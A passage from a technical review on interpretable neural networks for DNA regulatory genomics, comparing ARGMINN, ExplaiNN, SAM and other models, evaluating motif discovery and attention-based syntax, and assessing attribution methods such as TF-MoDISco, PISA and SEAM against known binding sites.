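SAM is less accurate than SpliceAI, a deep CNN that reads up to 10,000 letters around each position. Replacing SAM's aggregator with a network like SpliceAI raised the accuracy but made the motifs worse. SAM had a moderate lead on exons that appeared recently in human evolution, which were hard for all the models. SpliceAI's advantage elsewhere apparently doesn't come from the same 79 proteins, because mutating the sites where they should bind changed its predictions no more than usual.

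### What is the name of a unit worth?

Naming a unit "TFAP2C" implies a claim about sequence, that the unit responds to a particular pattern, and another about biology. Freezing the filter guarantees the first claim, but if the filter is refined, the claim must be checked. A second Tomtom search is quick, but a unit can match the original motif at q = 0.05 and still be closer to a different protein's motif. The best evidence is a constraint like SAM's, which prevents the unit from marking sites that the original motif ranks low, together with a test on data not used in training.

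The second claim is that the named protein is responsible. No filter can guarantee this, whether or not it is frozen, as Hoxc9 shows. The databases are also incomplete. The 2026 release of JASPAR added 306 profiles to its curated core, an increase of 12%, according to Ovek Baydar and colleagues. A frozen filter can't learn an uncatalogued motif, but an unfrozen one can learn it while still labelled with another protein's name.

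Gupta and colleagues prove that a network can recover hidden motifs from the final labels alone, with no starting motifs, if it predicts well and marks exactly as many sites as there really are. The proof assumes that motifs are local, never lie close together, contain everything relevant to the output, and are not interchangeable. Binding sites on RNA can overlap, which breaks the second assumption. In experiments with synthetic data, such as noisy pictures of digits arranged in a circle, the network located the hidden items with over 90% accuracy. Even in theory, though, the network recovers the motifs only up to reordering, so a unit may reliably mark every 7 without anything in the network connecting it to the number seven. Starting from known motifs supplies that connection, but it is reliable only to the extent that something has kept each unit matched to its starting motif.

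## Can a network with readable motifs also learn how motifs interact?

Some proteins bind only where two motifs occur in a certain order, orientation or spacing. Biologists call such rules motif syntax. ExplaiNN can't represent them for most pairs of different motifs, and tiSFM's interaction layer ignores distance. ARGMINN, a network from 2024, keeps one readable filter per motif and adds attention layers that can learn the syntax. On simulated DNA, it learned an arrangement rule that ExplaiNN could not. On real DNA, ExplaiNN predicted slightly better than ARGMINN, and the evidence that ARGMINN learned syntax there is weak.

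Alex Tseng and three colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech describe the network in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*. The workshop talk *A mechanistically interpretable neural-network architecture for discovery of regulatory genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea behind it, which is to limit what the network can express until a person can read every remaining solution.

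### A penalty for reading the same letters

ARGMINN's first layer has 8 filters, or 20 for predicting accessibility. Each filter is 8 to 15 letters long and has a bias and a ReLU. No pooling follows, so the next layers receive the exact position of every match. Koo and Eddy found that filters tend to learn only fragments of motifs when later layers receive exact positions, so Tseng and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective.

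At each position in the sequence, the penalty compares the filter with the highest activation, *a*, with every other filter *b* that is active close enough to cover some of the same letters. Each such pair adds

$$A_b\,\lVert W_a\rVert_1\,\lVert W_b\rVert_1$$

where *A*<sub>b</sub> is the activation of filter *b*, and ‖*W*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights on the shared letters. Suppose the strongest filter has a total weight of 2 on those letters, and the other filter has a total weight of 1.5 and an activation of 0.8. The penalty is then 0.8 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.4. It disappears if the second filter stops responding there, or if either filter gives up its weights on the shared letters. Two filters that hold the same motif, or interleaved parts of it, therefore cost a lot.

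A simpler penalty on the size of all filter weights removes small, meaningless weights. Training applies neither penalty for the first 10 of its 40 epochs, then raises their strength over the next 20. The overlap penalty's final multiplier is 10,000, so as the formula is written, the term of 2.4 would add 24,000 to the objective, while the prediction error of a network that guesses at random adds only about 0.7. Tseng and colleagues still call this penalty soft, because the network can incur some of it if that improves its predictions.

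The exact overlap multiplier seems not to matter much. Tseng and colleagues trained 100 networks with multipliers from 10 to 100 million on their simplest simulated dataset, in which a single motif marks the positive sequences, and accuracy and readability stayed about the same. When they added the penalty to an ordinary CNN instead of ARGMINN, the CNN's filters also learned clean, distinct motifs.

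Two filters can still share a long motif if they read different letters of it. This probably explains why ARGMINN used two or three filters for CTCF in every real dataset where CTCF mattered, since its filters there were 15 letters long and the CTCF motif has 19. The penalty may also cause trouble where the sites of two proteins overlap, because it discourages the network from recognising both.

### Attention that points back to a motif

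The attention layers combine the motif matches into a prediction. For each position, they receive the activations of all the filters and 16 numbers that encode the position. A separate list of 128 numbers, the memory, starts as all ones and records what the network has found so far.

Each attention layer computes a query from the memory, and a key and a value from the numbers at each position. The score of a position is the inner product of its key with the query, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer averages the values using these weights, passes the result through a small fully connected network, and adds the output to the memory. Every layer has four attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries.

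The memory starts the same way for every sequence, so the first layer's queries are always the same. The second layer's queries depend on what the first layer detected. For example, if the first layer detects one half of a binding site at position 240, the second layer can search for the other half a suitable distance away.

ARGMINN is easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer for two reasons. First, each attention head has one query for the whole sequence instead of one per position. For a 500-letter sequence scanned with ten-letter filters, that means 491 scores per head instead of 491², or about 241,000. Second, every layer takes its keys and values from the original motif activations, so a high score can be traced to one place in the sequence and the filters active there. In an ordinary transformer, the second layer takes them from the first layer's output, where each position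 already contains information from the others.

Tseng and colleagues list the sites the network used by taking every position with an attention score of at least 0.9. At each of these positions, they report any filter whose activation is at least that filter's average on the test set. The activation check is necessary because the attention score also depends on the position code.

A head's scores add up to 1, so only one position per head can reach 0.9. If a sequence has two equally good copies of a motif and a head gives each a score of 0.5, the method reports neither. A network with two attention layers can mark at most eight positions in a sequence.

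### Which motifs did ARGMINN find?

Tseng and colleagues compared ARGMINN with the filters of a small CNN, with ExplaiNN, and with TF-MoDISco, which grouped the stretches of sequence that mattered most to the CNN. They used six simulated datasets with planted motifs and five real ones covering CTCF and FOXA2 binding in a liver cell line and chromatin accessibility in three cell lines. The table gives the totals. "Copies" counts how many times a method found the relevant motifs, and "unrelated" counts patterns that matched none of them.

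| Method | Simulated: found, of 11 | Copies | Unrelated | Real: found, of 18 | Copies | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGMINN | 11 | 11 | 0 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| CNN filters | 11 | 18 | 22 | 11 | 38 | 12 |
| ExplaiNN | 11 | 25 | 13 | 15 | 39 | 12 |
| TF-MoDISco | 11 | 98 | 43 | 7 | 77 | 99 |

ARGMINN's list of motifs is the cleanest, and its motifs were the closest to the known ones for 25 of the 29 entries. In the FOXA2 data, it found motifs of the FOX, HNF4 and CEBP families, all of which biologists already associate with FOXA2 binding.

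The comparison puts TF-MoDISco at more of a disadvantage than it appears to. Tseng and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on a CNN with only 8 or 20 filters per layer, and it can't find a motif that the CNN didn't learn. They also cut its patterns, which are normally longer, to the length of the filters. In one simulation, a JUND site sometimes stood alone and sometimes had a TEAD4 site six letters after it. TF-MoDISco found the JUND motif 22 times. It may have reported the two arrangements as separate patterns, which would look like duplicates after the cut.

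The list of 18 relevant motifs also depends on the methods. Tseng and colleagues pooled the database matches from all the methods, using a very loose cutoff, and kept those with support in the literature, so a motif that every method missed is not on the list. The simulated results leave out TEAD4, although half of the positive sequences in that dataset contain it.

### Sites and spacings

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the attention scores locate binding sites better than a plain scan does. For the scan they used FIMO, a standard program that searches sequences for matches to a PWM, and ran it with ARGMINN's motifs and with TF-MoDISco's. They knew where the sites were in the simulated data. For the real data they used an independent map of footprints, which are short stretches of DNA that bound proteins shield from a DNA-cutting enzyme. The table gives averages over six simulated and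 four real datasets.

| Method | Simulated: precision | Simulated: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGMINN's attention | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| FIMO with ARGMINN's motifs | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| FIMO with TF-MoDISco's motifs | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On simulated data, attention was the most precise method in all six cases. On real data, FIMO with ARGMINN's motifs was more precise than attention in all four cases, so the filters were useful but the attention scores did not improve on a plain motif scan. The recall figures for real data mean little, because Tseng and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most confident sites from each method and the map combines the footprints of every protein in the cell.

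The syntax is read by grouping sequences according to which motifs the network marked, then tabulating the spacings between those motifs. For real data on REST, a protein whose binding site has two halves, the halves were either next to each other or about 9 to 14 letters apart, which agrees with laboratory work. But a network that recognised both halves and ignored the distance between them would produce the same table, because bound sequences have those spacings, so the table does not show whether the network learned them.

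A high attention score also doesn't show how a motif affects the prediction. That depends on the small fully connected networks, which nobody reads directly. Two motifs marked by high attention might interact, or their effects might simply add up.

Tseng and colleagues also used the syntax to design new DNA. They took the 20 most common motif patterns from a network trained on accessibility in liver cells and inserted them into scrambled sequences at the spacings they had found. Borzoi, a much larger network trained separately, predicted that the designed sequences would be far more accessible than the scrambled ones and about as accessible as natural open DNA. This is good evidence that the motifs matter but weak evidence about syntax, since they didn't test the same motifs at other spacings.

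### The REST task

The clearest test of interactions is a simulated one. Positive sequences had the left half of the REST site, a ten-letter gap, and then the right half. About half of the negatives had both halves in the wrong order or orientation. The others had a single half, two copies of the same half, or neither. (The shares printed for the negatives add up to 110%.)

A model that checks only whether both halves are present would get all the positives right but also accept about half of the negatives, for an accuracy of around 75%. ExplaiNN reached 73.4%. ARGMINN reached 90.9%, so it must have learned something about how the halves are arranged. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because some planted sites are too weak to tell from chance matches.

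In an easier version of the task, no negative had both halves, so adding up the evidence for each half was enough. ExplaiNN reached 85.6% on this version, close to ARGMINN's 88.3%, while the CNN got 77.1%. Tseng and colleagues report no CNN result for the harder task, so that task shows ARGMINN's advantage over a sum of motifs but leaves open whether it has one over ordinary networks.

### What the theorem proves

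Tseng and colleagues also prove that some ARGMINN network can recognise any arrangement of motifs that can be defined in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "every". In a sequence of limited length, any such definition can be written as a list of specific arrangements, at least one of which must be present. One entry might be

$$(b_{A,20}\ge t_A)\ \text{and}\ (b_{B,40}\ge t_B)$$

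where *b*<sub>A,20</sub> is the match score of motif A at position 20 and *t*<sub>A</sub> is the minimum score required. The proof assumes that the label depends only on which proteins bind, and that each letter of a site contributes separately to binding, as in a PWM.

The proof builds the network by hand. Each filter is a copy of one motif's PWM, and each arrangement on the list gets its own attention head. For the example above, the head's first-layer query puts nearly all the attention on position 20, and the fully connected network checks A's score there. If the score is high enough, the memory triggers a second-layer query for position 40, where the network checks B's score. An arrangement of *k* motifs takes *k* layers.

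The proof's construction needs a very large network. For example, the rule "A, then ten letters, then B, anywhere in a sequence of 500 letters", with motifs ten letters long, has 471 possible placements, so it needs 471 heads and a memory of about 236,000 numbers. The trained networks have 4 heads per layer and a memory of 128 numbers, so their success on the REST task must come from a smaller solution that the theorem doesn't describe.

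The filters in the proof would also incur a large overlap penalty. They have no negative weights and no bias, so nearly all of them are active at nearly every position. Adding a negative bias might fix this, but the proof covers only what the network can compute, not the training objective.

A corollary states that ExplaiNN can't recognise every such arrangement. Suppose each sequence contains two of the motifs A, B, C and D. The pairs AB and CD are positive and all other pairs are negative. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for what each motif adds to ExplaiNN's score, and τ for the score needed for a positive answer. Then

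$$a+b\ge\tau,\quad c+d\ge\tau,\quad a+c<\tau,\quad b+d<\tau$$

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the total is at least 2τ, while adding the last two shows that the same total is less than 2τ, which is impossible. The REST task has this structure if A and B are the two halves read from one DNA strand, and C and D are the same halves read from the other. The argument assumes that each unit responds to a single motif, so it does not cover a filter long enough to span a whole pair.

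The corollary limits what ExplaiNN can learn, because training can't find a rule that no setting of the weights can represent. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and follows the gradient on a limited set of examples, so it may settle on a different solution that fits those examples.

Nagai and colleagues point out that any sufficiently flexible network could learn the mapping from DNA to activity given unlimited data. In practice, a network's design matters because it changes which solutions training can easily reach. Fully connected layers, for instance, can in principle capture interactions across a whole sequence, but they need too much data to be efficient on DNA. The theorem therefore distinguishes ARGMINN from ExplaiNN but not from an ordinary deep network, and only experiments can show what ARGMINN learns.

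### Accuracy on simulated and real data

Tseng and colleagues gave the three networks the same number and length of first-layer filters and kept the networks' overall sizes as similar as possible. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| Dataset | ARGMINN | CNN | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: SPI1 | 0.898, 0.955 | 0.887, 0.949 | 0.895, 0.951 |
| Simulated: TAL1 and GATA1 | 0.884, 0.954 | 0.838, 0.910 | 0.856, 0.939 |
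| Simulated: E2F6 and MAX | 0.908, 0.971 | 0.895, 0.948 | 0.871, 0.944 |
| Simulated: JUND and TEAD4 | 0.988, 0.999 | 0.981, 0.997 | 0.984, 0.999 |
| Simulated: REST, easier version | 0.883, 0.947 | 0.771, 0.835 | 0.856, 0.929 |
| Simulated: SPI1 and CTCF | 0.909, 0.968 | 0.860, 0.931 | 0.900, 0.955 |
| Real: CTCF binding | 0.769, 0.848 | 0.775, 0.850 | 0.782, 0.859 |
| Real: FOXA2 binding | 0.728, 0.805 | 0.734, 0.809 | 0.730, 0.810 |
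| Real: accessibility, HepG2 | 0.730, 0.816 | 0.730, 0.812 | 0.741, 0.824 |
| Real: accessibility, HL-60 | 0.753, 0.833 | 0.760, 0.842 | 0.769, 0.853 |
| Real: accessibility, K562 | 0.762, 0.848 | 0.768, 0.852 | 0.774, 0.860 |

ARGMINN has the highest accuracy on all six simulated datasets. Each test used 1,280 sequences, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The differences on the SPI1 and JUND datasets are therefore too small to distinguish from sampling error. The CNN's deficits of 5 to 11 points on the TAL1/GATA1, REST and SPI1/CTCF datasets are too large for sampling error to explain.

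ARGMINN has the lowest accuracy on four of the five real datasets and ties for lowest on the fifth. On average, it is about half a point behind the CNN and one point behind ExplaiNN. Tseng and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair because the gaps are small.

They expected something like it. They argue that real DNA contains signals that help prediction but reveal little about regulation, such as the share of G and C in a sequence or very rare motifs, and that a less interpretable network can exploit them. The negative examples in the real data were random stretches of the genome, which probably differ from bound or open DNA in overall composition, and that difference would help prediction.

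But ExplaiNN, which has one filter per unit and was also built to be interpretable, had the highest AUROC on all five real datasets, above the CNN. Interpretability therefore does not seem to explain ARGMINN's lower scores. ExplaiNN may be able to use GC content through a unit that responds weakly to any GC-rich sequence, whereas ARGMINN's overlap penalty discourages such a filter. Choosing negatives with the same GC content as the positives would test this.

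These signals are also probably not all spurious. A rare motif may be a real binding site, and sequence composition can be part of the mechanism. Using their models, Saveliev and colleagues found that the density of the letter pair CG predicts where a chemical mark returns on mouse chromatin. They point out that the protein KDM2B binds that pair and recruits the machinery responsible for the mark.

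The number of filters may matter more. The overlap penalty makes ARGMINN use a whole filter for each motif, so 20 filters can cover at most 20 motifs, and fewer if a motif needs a separate filter for each DNA strand. An ordinary CNN can build more patterns by combining shared fragments. Koo and Eddy saw the same limitation when wide pooling forced their filters to learn whole motifs, and adding filters removed it.

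The other networks were small too. Basset has 300 filters in its first layer, and Novakovsky and colleagues found that ExplaiNN needed about 100 units on their binding data, whereas the CNN here had three convolutional layers of 8 or 20 filters. With ten-letter filters in the first layer, its last convolutional layer covers only 18 letters at a time, too few for both halves of a REST site with a wide gap. Something seems to have held all three networks back, because none got more than 78.2% right on the real CTCF task, even though CTCF has an unusually distinctive motif.

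Tseng and colleagues trained three networks for each architecture and kept the one with the best test accuracy. This makes all the scores slightly too high and favours whichever design varies most between runs. They don't report the spread between runs, so a one-point gap on real data could be due to chance, although ExplaiNN's lead is consistent.

### Robustness to misleading sequence

If ARGMINN ignores spurious signals, its accuracy should fall less when those signals change. Tseng and colleagues trained the networks on simulated sequences with a background of 50% G and C, then tested them on backgrounds from 5% to 95%. ARGMINN's accuracy fell the least.

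They also attacked the CNN on the SPI1 task, where it was normally about 88% accurate. In the first attack, they strung together short sequences that strongly activated its filters but contained no SPI1 motif. All the resulting sequences were negatives, but the CNN classified 45% of them as positive, so its accuracy fell to 55%. In the second, they planted a real SPI1 site among sequences that strongly suppressed the filters, and accuracy fell to 48%.

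ARGMINN should resist this attack, because the sequences that most strongly activate its filters are the motifs themselves. But Tseng and colleagues do not report its accuracy under attack. A different method, such as changing a sequence one letter at a time and watching the output, might reveal other weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues ran a related test on all three networks, each trained on SPI1. They used Ledidi, which edits a sequence to raise a network's prediction, to make 1,024 sequences with each network. The sequences made with ARGMINN contained the strongest SPI1 sites. This suggests that raising ARGMINN's prediction requires improving the motif, while other changes can also raise the predictions of the other two networks.

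The best support from real data comes from genetic variants associated with how open a stretch of DNA is. Some of these variants cause the difference in openness, and others tend to be inherited along with the cause. ARGMINN separated the two groups more accurately than the other networks did, based on how much each variant changed a network's prediction. A network that is slightly less accurate overall may therefore be better at predicting the effect of a single mutation. The variants came from chromosome 1, which Tseng and colleagues had also used to choose the best of the three runs.

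### Later attempts to read interactions

Attention does not always reveal interactions this well. Jabeen and Ben-Hur tested another attention network, SATORI 2.0, in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (2026). SATORI 2.0 has ordinary filters and an ordinary attention layer, and it reports pairs of filters that have higher attention scores in positive sequences than in a background set.

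One simulation tested SATORI on sequences containing 60 interacting pairs drawn from 25 motifs. The network had an AUROC of 0.88, but its list of interactions had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of only 0.33. Adding a recurrent layer raised the AUROC to 0.96 and the F1 score to 0.36. Listing all 300 possible pairs of the 25 motifs would also give an F1 score of 0.33, but that requires knowing the motifs, which SATORI had to discover.

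The simulation may explain why the network predicted well but found so few interactions. Each positive sequence had six sites (three pairs), while negatives had one to three. Counting sites would largely separate the classes, so the network could predict well without learning much about which motifs belonged together.

SATORI 2.0 adds an entropy penalty, which pushes each row of attention scores to concentrate on a few positions. A row of four scores has an entropy of 1.39 if attention is spread evenly, and 0.17 if one position gets 0.97 and the others get 0.01 each. Jabeen and Ben-Hur found that the penalty removed false interactions in the simulations, but lowered the AUROC of the basic network from 0.82 to 0.79 on human promoters and from 0.82 to 0.77 on open chromatin in the plant *Arabidopsis*. On real data they could count the reported interactions and look them up in a database of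 protein contacts, but a longer list of interactions isn't necessarily more accurate.

Nagai and colleagues also describe attention maps for single sequences as often noisy, and mention methods that combine maps from many sequences. They warn that an apparent interaction between motifs may only be the sum of their separate effects passed through a nonlinear function. For example, two motifs whose effects add on a log-odds scale can appear to interact when the output is a probability.

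Like ARGMINN, *InfluenceNet*, a preprint from November 2025, aims to show how motifs cooperate or compete across distances without post-hoc analysis, but its network is convolutional.

Saveliev and colleagues use a decision tree instead of a neural network for the final model, and its branches express the interactions. One of their tasks was to predict where RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses on human DNA. They used 249,836 pause sites and an equal number of other sites from the same genes. All their models with ten features reached an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96. The tree splits sites by whether the letter at the pause is G, whether the next letter is C or T, and how many Gs are in the ten letters before the pause. Each split can depend on the result of the previous one, so a person can follow an interaction by reading down a branch. But in this task the useful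 letters are at fixed distances from the pause, so the model doesn't have to find them first, as it would with motifs in an enhancer.

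## Can the motifs read from these networks be trusted?

The motifs can be trusted only partly, because researchers have tested motif-tied networks less thoroughly than the methods they could replace. The usual alternative is to train a black-box network, score how much each letter of a sequence matters to its predictions, and group the important stretches into motifs. A 2026 audit found that different scoring methods often rank the letters differently and that, for some proteins, the highest scores almost never fall on known binding sites. The audit did not cover motif-tied networks. The best outside check on motif-tied networks comes from two studies of mutations in the transcription factor IRF4, in which experiments on the mutant proteins supported motifs that ExplaiNN had found.

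### Scoring every letter

The simplest scoring method, in silico mutagenesis, changes one letter at a time and records how much the prediction changes. A 200-letter sequence needs 600 extra predictions, three for each letter. Gradients are faster because one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the output with respect to every input number. Multiplying the slopes by the one-hot input gives a score for each letter present. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from a neutral baseline to the real sequence. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each part of the network with its activity on a reference sequence and passes the differences back to the letters. In both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real sequence and the baseline.

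Two methods can give the same motif different scores without either being wrong. Suppose a network outputs 1 whether a sequence contains one copy of a motif or two. In a sequence with two copies, in silico mutagenesis scores each copy 0, because destroying either one leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients, starting from an empty baseline, scores each copy 0.5, because it divides the credit for the output between them.

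Some of the variation is noise, though. Nagai and colleagues trace part of this noise to the one-hot encoding. A real position holds one letter, but a gradient also measures how the output would respond to impossible inputs, such as slightly more of all four letters at once. Subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position removes that component.

### Grouping the stretches into motifs

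Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the standard way to turn importance scores into motifs. They reason that a network spreads a motif over many filters, while a letter's importance score combines information from all of them.

TF-MoDISco first sums the scores in every short window and compares the totals with those from shuffled sequences, or with a noise distribution fitted to the low scores. It then takes the highest-scoring window, widens it on both sides, discards windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats. Shrikumar and colleagues call the resulting stretches seqlets. By default at least 3% of the windows pass, however weak the scores are, so even a network that has learned nothing useful will yield some seqlets, which the later steps have to remove.

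If the network has several outputs, the program then sorts the seqlets by which outputs they raise or lower. Within each group it compares seqlets in pairs, roughly at first and then more carefully for each one's 500 nearest neighbours. Shrikumar and colleagues use a different similarity measure from ordinary correlation, which one large score can dominate. In their example, a row of seven scores has a correlation of 0.98 with a row that matches it only at the largest score, and 0.87 with a row that matches it everywhere else. The comparison also uses estimates of how the absent letters would have scored, which helps to show where a site tolerates a substitute. The program then clusters similar seqlets and averages them to produce the motifs.

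According to *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, recovering the motifs by this procedure typically takes more than ten times as long as training the network. In the paper's tests, TF-MoDISco also returned more redundant and unrelated patterns than ARGMINN did.

### The 2026 audit

Shasha Zhou, Mingyu Huang and Ke Li of the University of Exeter carried out the audit in *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They collected 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that apply interpretability methods in genomics, and used a language model to extract what each paper did. The extraction was 98% correct on 100 papers that one of them checked by hand. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. In nearly half, they inspected the results and judged whether they made sense, and in only 2.81%, about 100 papers, they tested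 the findings in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successful examples. The search also picked up work on proteins and gene expression, so these figures describe the field broadly and not motif finding in particular.

Zhou, Huang and Li then ran their own test on three large models that other groups had pretrained on genomes (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3). They trained the models further to predict the binding of five transcription factors, then explained each model with five methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of a sequence, and the categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at the others.

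To check the explanations against biology, they used known binding sites from the UniBind database. In each sequence, they found the stretch of the same length as the known site that had the highest total score, and measured how much of the site it covered. The table gives the results for NTv3, the most accurate model. The fourth column is calculated from the dataset sizes they report.

| Protein | Why they chose it | NTv3 accuracy | Sequences with a known site | Median overlap with the site |
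|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Easy case | 95.0% | 41% | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Easy case | 88.5% | 26% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif | 94.1% | 35% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds in GC-rich DNA | 87.2% | 11% | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in AT-rich promoters | 85.3% | 5% | Near 0 |

The low scores for SP1 and TBP may not mean that the explanations were wrong. Only 5% of the TBP sequences contained a known site. If about half of the sequences were bound, then roughly nine in ten bound sequences had no known site, and the model had to recognise them by other features, such as their share of A and T. A method that correctly identified those features would still score near zero. Zhou, Huang and Li also think that background composition misled the methods, but we cannot tell from the overlap score whether the model or the explanation missed the motif.

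Zhou, Huang and Li's deletion test was meant to examine the model alone. They masked the positions of each sequence in the order of importance each method gave, expecting a good ranking to make the prediction collapse quickly. Integrated gradients and in silico mutagenesis generally did best. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction hardly changed with any method. They conclude that no method found what drove the prediction. A model that relied on overall composition would give the same result, because no small group of letters would matter much.

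The methods also disagreed with one another. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two methods rank all positions, averaged at most 0.373 for any pair of methods and was about zero for some. Most positions in a sequence lie outside any motif, so this figure depends heavily on how the methods order letters that hardly matter. Comparing each method's top 20 positions is more relevant to motifs. The best pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, had a Jaccard similarity (shared positions divided by all positions on either list) of 0.494. The two methods therefore typically shared about two thirds of their top positions, not fewer than half, as Zhou, Huang and Li describe it. For example, two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different ones, which gives a similarity of 0.48. Other pairs shared fewer positions.

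The audit is good evidence against trusting a single site highlighted by one method, but it is weaker evidence against motifs like the 353 that Ovek Baydar and colleagues extracted for JASPAR. Those motifs came from small networks, whereas the audited models were large and pretrained. TF-MoDISco also averages over many seqlets, which can reveal a motif that is hard to see in any single sequence.

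### Better post-hoc methods

A standard attribution score gives one number per letter, so it can miss a motif that raises the signal in one place and lowers it in another. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) solves this with PISA, which scores the effect of each input letter on each position of the predicted profile. If a motif lowers the signal by 4 at its centre and raises it by 2 on each side, the standard score is 0, but PISA gives a separate score for each of the three effects.

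In fruit-fly embryos, McAnany and colleagues found that a repeat of the letters CA causes a dip in accessibility about 50 letters wide, with slightly raised shoulders, although its ordinary scores at one enhancer were close to zero. When they replaced 712 of these repeats in the model's input, the dips flattened while the total signal barely changed. PISA also revealed errors that come from the experiment. The enzyme in ATAC-seq prefers to cut certain sequences, and this preference appeared as a band of purely local effects, which disappeared when they corrected for it. The CA test ran only in the model, so it shows that PISA describes the model well, but a laboratory experiment would have to confirm that the repeats have the same effect in a cell.

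SEAM, described by Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, deals with noise by averaging attribution maps. It makes 100,000 copies of one stretch of DNA, each with about 10% of its letters changed at random, and computes a map for every copy. It then clusters the maps, averages each cluster, and measures how much each position varies among the copies in a cluster. At a position that doesn't matter, about a tenth of the copies have a new letter, which gives an entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.63 bits. At a position that a binding site needs, nearly all the copies that keep the site have the same letter, so the entropy is close to zero.

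In one fly enhancer, SEAM showed that changing a single letter turned an AP-1 site, which raises activity, into a site for the repressor TTK. TF-MoDISco would not reveal such a switch, because it pools short stretches from many places and discards the rest of each sequence. Seitz and colleagues report that their results held up when they changed the attribution method, which suggests that averaging removes much of the disagreement that the audit found in single attribution maps. SEAM also separates the motifs from a diffuse background that survives mutation. At one human promoter, this background followed GC content, and at other promoters it was similar in models trained on ATAC-seq and on DNase-seq. Sequence composition may therefore be a real part of what some models have learned about regulation, and not always a shortcut. However, SEAM needs 100,000 attribution maps for each stretch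 of DNA.

Nagai and colleagues recommend combining several methods, since none gives a complete explanation, and testing the result by editing sequences. Removing a motif shows whether the prediction depends on it. Inserting the motif into many random sequences and averaging the predictions shows whether it is enough on its own. These tests work on any network, including those with units tied to motifs.

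### Do the named units drive the predictions?

In ExplaiNN, switching off a unit changes the score by exactly that unit's contribution, so the explanation must be faithful at the level of units. The link between a unit and its logo is much less certain, because the dense layers can reverse a filter's meaning, as they did in Saraswat and colleagues' CTCF-like unit. Anchor mixing and the false mark at position 88 are reasons for caution with CMKN too.

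A direct test would be to scramble one site and check whether the score falls by the amount the network attributes to that site. The papers that introduced ExplaiNN, tiSFM and CMKN do not appear to report this test for whole sets of sequences. Novakovsky and colleagues compared FOX-like units in ExplaiNN and DanQ, but that comparison covered only one family of motifs.

The layers above the motifs raise a similar problem in ARGMINN and SAM. Researchers can read from the first layer which patterns the network can detect, but to learn how later layers use those patterns, they need the same removal and insertion tests as for a black box. Those tests are easier with a motif-tied network because the motifs to try are already listed. SAM's swap test is one of the few attempts to check whether later layers use the units as their names suggest.

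### Would another training run find the same motifs?

Unit weights can change between runs even when the predictions don't. Suppose two ExplaiNN units learn the same motif and always give the same output *u*. Their joint contribution is

$$(w_1+w_2)\,u$$

so weights of 3 and 0, of 1.5 and 1.5, or of 5 and −2 all give identical predictions. Someone reading a single heatmap of weights could conclude from the last pair that one version of the motif discourages binding. Adding up the contributions of all units with the same motif before comparing runs would remove this ambiguity.

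There is little evidence on whether these networks learn the same motifs each time they are trained. tiSFM gave several motifs high weights in every cross-validation run, but every run started from the same database motifs, so this tests only the weights, not motif discovery. Tseng and colleagues trained 100 ARGMINN networks, but these had only one simulated motif to find. The most demanding test used ordinary networks. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues trained a thousand of them, and fewer than half found the HNF1A motif. A similar experiment with ExplaiNN would show how many of its units are likely to reappear when it is retrained.

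Novakovsky and colleagues showed that ExplaiNN can find similar motifs in data from different kinds of experiment. They trained it on data for the protein GATA3 from living cells and from three kinds of test-tube assay. The best motifs from all four sources looked alike, resembled JASPAR's motif for GATA3, and performed about equally well. They made this comparison for only one protein, whose motif is well known.

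### Which protein does a motif belong to?

The GATA3 comparison also helps link the motif to a protein. Inside a cell, a protein's binding sites often lie beside those of its partners. McAnany and colleagues note that networks trained on a single protein's binding data can learn the partners' motifs too. A test-tube assay measures binding to DNA outside the cell, so neighbouring proteins are unlikely to explain the motif it produces.

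A motif match can't rule out a closely related protein, which is why tiSFM confused Hoxc9 with Hoxa9. TF-MoDISco has the same limitation, since it too reports only a pattern of letters. Sometimes a more complete motif narrows the choice. Nuclear receptors, a family that includes the androgen receptor, can bind single sites or pairs of sites in different arrangements. For 12 of these proteins, ExplaiNN recovered motifs faithful to those in JASPAR, whereas the motif finder STREME often reported only one half of a pair. Otherwise the researcher needs evidence from outside the network, such as which family members the cell produces. Changing the protein and seeing whether the motif changes too gives stronger evidence, and mutations in IRF4 have made this possible.

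### Checking motifs against a mutated protein

Immune cells need IRF4 for several purposes, including turning B cells into antibody-producing plasma cells. It binds the ISRE site, which contains GAAA three times. It also binds together with AP-1 at two kinds of composite site. In AICE1, TTTC comes four places before the AP-1 motif TGASTCA, and in AICE2, GAAA comes directly before it.

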